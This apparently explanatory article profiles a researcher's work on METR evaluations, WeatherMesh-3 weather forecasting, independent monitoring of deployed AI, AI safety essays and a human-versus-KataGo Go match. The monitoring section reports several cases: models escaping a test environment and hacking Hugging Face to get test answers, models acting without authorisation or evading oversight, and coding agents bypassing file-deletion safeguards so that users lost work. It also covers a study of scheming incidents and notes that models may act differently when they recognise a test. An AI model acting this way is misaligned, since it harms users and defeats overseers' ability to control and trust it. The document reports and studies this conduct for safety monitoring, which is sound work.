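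For the update, METR also tested models on work that a program cannot easily grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

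## Later work: weather forecasting, monitoring of deployed AI, and essays

### WeatherMesh-3

At WindBorne Systems, Du went from testing AI models to building one. *WeatherMesh-3* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network for global weather forecasting. Du and Lyna Kim are listed in an author note as equal contributors and corresponding authors, ahead of six colleagues. This is much better evidence of a leading role than her place in METR's long author lists. However, she did not start the project, as WeatherMesh had been in daily use since March 2024, four months before the start date The Org gives for her.

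Traditional forecasting programs calculate the physics of the atmosphere step by step on large computers. Machine-learning models instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They typically predict six hours ahead, output the result as a full weather map, then use that map as input to predict the next six hours. Converting to and from a map at each step takes computing time and can add error.

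WeatherMesh-3 uses an encoder to compress the initial weather map, which has a point every quarter of a degree, into a learned representation on a two-degree grid. A processor moves this representation forward six hours or one hour at a time, and a decoder turns it back into a map only after the last step. A 20-hour forecast, for example, takes three six-hour steps and two one-hour steps.

WeatherMesh-3 produces a 14-day global forecast in 12 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The team compared its forecasts from March to July 2024 with those of HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model. WeatherMesh-3 had the lower error on all but one of 690 targets, and its error in one-day forecasts of temperature near the ground was 37.7% lower.

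Du and colleagues caution that HRES is not tuned for root mean squared error, the measure they used. This measure favours blurry forecasts because a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two mistakes. The team notes that a blurrier forecast can score better and still be less useful. They also scored both models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. WeatherMesh-3 had trained on earlier years of ERA5, which probably gave it a further advantage. WeatherMesh-3 was relatively weak against the European centre's own AI model at 14 days.

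In a forum comment in summer 2026, Du called weather forecasting "the last domain that I worked in". That suggests she had left the field by then and that The Org's listing of WindBorne as her current job is out of date.

### The Susan Calvin Project

The Susan Calvin Project is probably named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. According to EBSCO's *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, Dr Susan Calvin is a "robopsychologist" who deals with problems that arise as robots become more intelligent, especially in how they interpret "harm".

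In her post about the project, Du argues that evaluations need to be combined with real-world monitoring. She thinks AI companies can and should monitor their own traffic, but she also wants an independent party to hold them accountable and monitor open models. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't inspect the traffic.

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London explain in more detail why testing is not enough. They study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Test scenarios are often artificial, and some practically invite the model to misbehave. A test may also show that a model can do something without showing that it tends to. The 2023 ARC Evals study had this limit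 by design because it measured only ability. Experiments also cannot establish how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a monitor outside the companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including one still in testing, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, but the public learned from OpenAI how its models had come to carry out the intrusion.

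OpenAI has since made its reporting more regular. In September it published a disclosure framework and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Pearl, *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model*, 2026). It also released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that acted without authorisation or evaded oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). This is the self-monitoring that Du asks of AI companies. It doesn't provide the independent check, because OpenAI is still reporting on itself, and it doesn't cover open models that other people run.

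Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer the best test so far of whether an outsider can detect much without access to company data. They searched the social network X for posts that combined words for AI systems with words suggesting scheming, and kept only posts with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. After an initial screening, they scored each report out of nine for the strength of its evidence. They merged duplicates and counted reports that scored five or more as incidents. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from 183,420 transcripts.

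In some of the incidents, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. The team also found behaviours that researchers had previously reported only in experiments, but no catastrophic cases. The team relied only on public posts, without any company's cooperation, and the method works for any model whose users share what they see. The team states that nobody currently monitors such incidents across all AI models, which is similar to the gap Du describes.

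The 698 incidents were "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned behaviour the model did not try to hide and hidden behaviour that served no misaligned goal. There was about one incident for every 263 transcripts, but the team had searched for posts about scheming, so the proportion in ordinary use could be far lower.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might, because more use would produce more incidents even if the models were no more likely to misbehave.

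The method also depends on a user noticing something wrong and posting it, so it misses models that successfully deceive their users or misbehave inside a company before release. A search of X would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack until someone announced it. Screenshots can be faked too, although the team considers shared conversation links reliable.

The study therefore supports Du's view that outside monitoring is useful and that companies should also monitor their own traffic, since outsiders and companies can each detect things the other can't. It gives weaker support to her point about open models, because outsiders can collect what users of those models choose to post but can't inspect private use any more than the developer can.

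A dedicated monitor could also pick up incidents faster. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, which favour dramatic stories, and can take weeks or months to add a case. The EU's AI Act gives companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response might need the information within hours or even minutes, and public posts can sometimes supply it that quickly.

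### Essays on the AI safety movement

Two of Du's essays question how people concerned about AI try to recruit and persuade others. She opens one by warning that she is "feeling frustrated, and therefore somewhat uncharitable". In it, she criticizes calls for people to "drop everything and pivot into AI safety" and links to several recent examples. Du had made a similar move when she went from physics to Redwood Research.

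The other essay begins with a call to action that included a line like "we need someone to convince your parents". Du asks whether anyone needs to convince her parents, who "we" are, and why it matters what her parents think about the subject.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, though not a reply to Du, gives one answer to the last question. Politicians respond to what they think voters want, so the opinions of people outside the field affect what governments do. The article also claims that AI safety has traditionally shut the public out, and that most Americans already dislike the direction AI is taking. If so, many parents already think something is wrong, though their reasons may differ from those of AI safety researchers, since the article describes people whose immediate worries are social and economic. It suggests that these worries could also lead people to take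 extreme risks seriously, if established advocates give up some control over the message.

### The gap between people and superintelligence

In another essay, Du discusses a claim she says she often sees. Her example is the writer Aella's statement that the gap between you and less intelligent people is tiny compared with the gap between you and a superintelligence. Du writes that a few months earlier she "would have more or less believed this".

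The claim resembles a well-known chart associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. The chart places a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee much further down. How widely human intelligence varies matters for forecasts. If the range is narrow, AI could go from economically useful to dangerously capable very quickly, while a wide range would give people longer to prepare.

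Yudkowsky has since agreed he underestimated the distance between the two people on the chart, but added that AI had still covered it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or roughly five years. His concession does not refute Aella's statement, because the human range could be wider than the chart suggests and still be small compared with the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

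### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In Go, the stronger side can give the weaker one a head start, so people can measure the gap between the best human and a superhuman program. Du, who had studied the Go network Leela Zero at Redwood, returned to the game after a match in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's leading player, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo 2–1. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the third by 11.5 points, according to a Korean newspaper report, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026).

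The handicap let Shin place two stones before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that this was worth about 18 points at the start. In an even game, the player who moves second normally receives about 7.5 points as compensation, but KataGo received only half a point.

Du asked on LessWrong and Twitter how to interpret the result. She had thought KataGo was "far, far ahead of any human player", and as far as she could tell, Shin had not used the kind of trick that had beaten Go programs before. *Human games* describes one such trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, beat a strong KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting its blind spot for circular groups. The exploit worked even when Pelrine gave the program a nine-stone handicap.

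One commenter cited estimates that rated Shin at 3060 and AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, at 3040. Du replied that this didn't resolve her confusion. A year after the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo Zero was beating AlphaGo Lee 100–0. KataGo's creator said in 2020 that KataGo was very likely much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero. KataGo had continued to train since then.

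Du's reasoning is good evidence that KataGo would easily win an even match, but weaker evidence about how it would do in a handicap match. A 100–0 score shows that one side is consistently better, but not by how many points. A program that is reliably ten points better than its opponent could win almost every even game and still lose most games in which it starts 18 points behind. Another commenter considered two stones a substantial handicap at this level and recalled an old saying that a grandmaster would want three stones to play against God.

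KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, and one commenter thought it remarkable that they were so strong when the largest language models are vastly bigger. Du was less surprised, writing that in weather forecasting, a model with around 100 million parameters can outperform the best physics-based models.

None of the answers fully satisfied her, and she spent about a day looking into the question for a second post.

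Morse's interview with Lantz suggests that her surprise was reasonable. FineArt, another top Go program, often plays professionals online with the same two-stone handicap and wins about 90% of the games. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or just under 3%. Shin is much better than a typical professional, however, and the online games allow only a minute per move.

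The match gave Shin far more time. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Morse also believes the organisers had turned down some of KataGo's settings for handicap games. In its full handicap mode, KataGo assumes it can examine more continuations than its opponent, so it tries aggressive moves that a weaker player may fail to answer. Without that mode it plays more safely, which suits an opponent protecting a lead.

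Preparation also helped Shin win the second game, by 4.5 points. He steered one corner into a long and notoriously difficult opening sequence, which filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse explained that KataGo would predict that a human would make mistakes in such a complicated fight, but Shin had memorised the right moves by studying KataGo's play.

The third game is harder to dismiss. Shin gave up only about seven of his initial 18 points, and Morse noted that a loss of this size would have made for a close game even without the extra stone. Morse did not believe Shin was that close to KataGo's level. He thought Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo throughout the match, and that KataGo's advantage was that it judged far more accurately who was ahead in a given position.

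The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Morse expects that next time they may switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns. A second win for Shin under those conditions would be much stronger evidence that the best human is within two stones of KataGo.
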